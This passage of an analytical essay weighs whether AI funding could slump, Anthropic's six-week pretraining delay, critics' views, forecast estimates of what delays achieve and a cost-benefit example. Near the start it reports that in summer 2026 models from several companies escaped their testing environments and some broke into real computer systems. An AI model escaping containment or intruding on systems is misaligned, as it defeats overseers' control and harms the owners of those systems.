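The part about harm has weaker support. Investment in self-driving cars boomed despite the death in Tempe in 2018. Johnson recounts that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments, and some broke into real computer systems. The Nasdaq then reached its record high, and Anthropic raised more money in its share offering than any company before it. These incidents did limited damage, so they cannot show how investors would respond to a catastrophe.

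Caution helped individual companies. Waymo, for example, kept its permits and funding while Cruise lost both. This is a good reason for a company to be careful, but much weaker evidence that one company's caution protects the whole field.

### Are the old slumps a poor guide?

Another group rejects both arguments because it thinks we can learn little from the slumps of the 1970s and 1980s about what would happen now. Early AI depended on a few government sponsors and had no product to sell, whereas today's AI companies have customers and private investors.

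Haigh lists the lack of a product among the reasons ARPA's cuts hurt so much, which supports the premise about the past. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, supported the premise about the present in October, when he said that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 and told investors, "We can fund this plan". Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong cloud growth, according to Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*.

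A laboratory that lost ARPA's support in 1970 had almost no other source of funding, whereas a company with paying customers can survive the loss of an investor.

Private money has left AI before. Expert systems companies had customers and investors in the 1980s, then lost most of their market. Carmakers and venture investors funded self-driving cars, but much of that funding disappeared within two years of the 2021 peak. Private funders can withdraw faster than a government agency because they do not have to wait for the next budget.

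Revenue also doesn't guarantee profit. The four big companies had $62 billion left over in the year to September after paying for their operations and capital spending, 70 percent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Meta told investors that its Muse AI was very expensive to run. It expected to cut that cost more than tenfold within a year, and said Muse would be profitable once its revenue had grown. Such plans depend on lenders and shareholders being willing to wait for profits.

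Funding is also still concentrated. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and in 2026 four companies planned to spend a combined total of over $700 billion. These companies are far richer than ARPA was and are managed separately. But the same investors own shares in all four, so they could all come under pressure to cut spending at the same time.

The old slumps are therefore a poor guide to how large a fall would be or which companies would survive it. They are a better guide to causes, because investors in 2026 asked much the same questions about cost and usefulness as the ALPAC committee did in 1966.

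### Self-serving, or too small?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

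The timing is somewhat suspicious. Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that it was not a safe AI company. But Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan. They came mainly from the teams that build its models. Reassigning them is expensive and harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

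David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). This could be true of some of the proposed laws, since a large company can more easily afford audits and evaluators. But the charge is a weak objection to the delay itself, which restricted only Anthropic.

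Other critics wanted much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". He thinks that by racing to build superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the results from its model:

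| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before research use, for every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because most progress continues through Anthropic's other research. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every model and stops each one from immediately speeding up work on the next. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the longest wait highly uncertain. His group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

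Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because if Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead but postpones dangerous capabilities by less than a week. The delay is hard to justify as a way to slow AI down, but makes more sense as time to make one model safer, which is how Amodei described it.

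### What a delay costs and what it might save

An example with invented numbers shows when such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a company could release a model now or spend six weeks improving its safeguards first. Each week of delay costs it $100 million in lost profit. The chance of a serious incident is 2 percent without the extra work and 1 percent with it. An incident would cost $100 billion, including the harm to victims and the money other AI companies would lose as investors left.

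The delay is worthwhile if

*weeks of delay × cost per week < reduction in probability × loss from an incident*

The left side is 6 × $100 million, or $0.6 billion. The right side is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. The delay therefore gains $0.4 billion on average, though this result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
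| None | $0.6 billion | $1 billion | gain of $0.4 billion |
| Each week costs $200 million | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | loss of $0.2 billion |
| The risk falls only to 1.9 percent | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion | loss of $0.5 billion |
| The company counts only its own loss, $10 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion | loss of $0.5 billion |

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it reduces the risk. A company can estimate the weekly cost from its sales, and doubling that cost turns a modest gain into an even smaller loss. The reduction in risk is much harder to estimate, and could easily be a tenth of what the company hopes. If the delay doesn't reduce the risk at all, it wastes $600 million, however terrible the incident would have been. So what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks matters more than whether the delay lasts six weeks or eight.

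The last row shows why companies may delay too little. If the company counted only its own losses, the delay would have to reduce the risk by six percentage points to be justified. The whole risk is only two points, so no improvement would be enough. Most of the benefit goes to other people, which is a good argument for requiring such delays by law.

The example leaves out competitors. If customers switch to a less careful rival's model during the delay, the total risk falls by less, or even rises. A rule that applied to every company would largely avoid this problem.

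### Why a slump would be a poor substitute

People who want slower AI development might welcome a fall in funding, because less money would mean fewer chips and data centres, and probably slower progress. Lifland's group wants to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and a deep enough slump would have a similar effect without a new law.

But a slump would also reduce safety work. Alignment research and security bring in little direct revenue, so companies are tempted to cut them when investors want quick returns. Anthropic could move more than 100 people away from building models because it had plenty of money. A company short of cash would have good reason to move them back and to release new models sooner.

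People would keep using and depending on today's models after the staff who maintain their safeguards had left. When MYCIN's makers stopped updating it, its advice went out of date, but this hurt nobody because no hospital relied on the program.

Investors also don't choose what to cut by how dangerous it is. The 1986 deficit cuts spared missile defence, the project that critics of military computing feared most, and took money from other research. In 2026 investors sold shares in the companies with the weakest finances. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computers, had lost at least half their value by 5 November. Two weeks later Anthropic, whose chief executive was warning that AI needed to slow down, completed the largest share offering in history.
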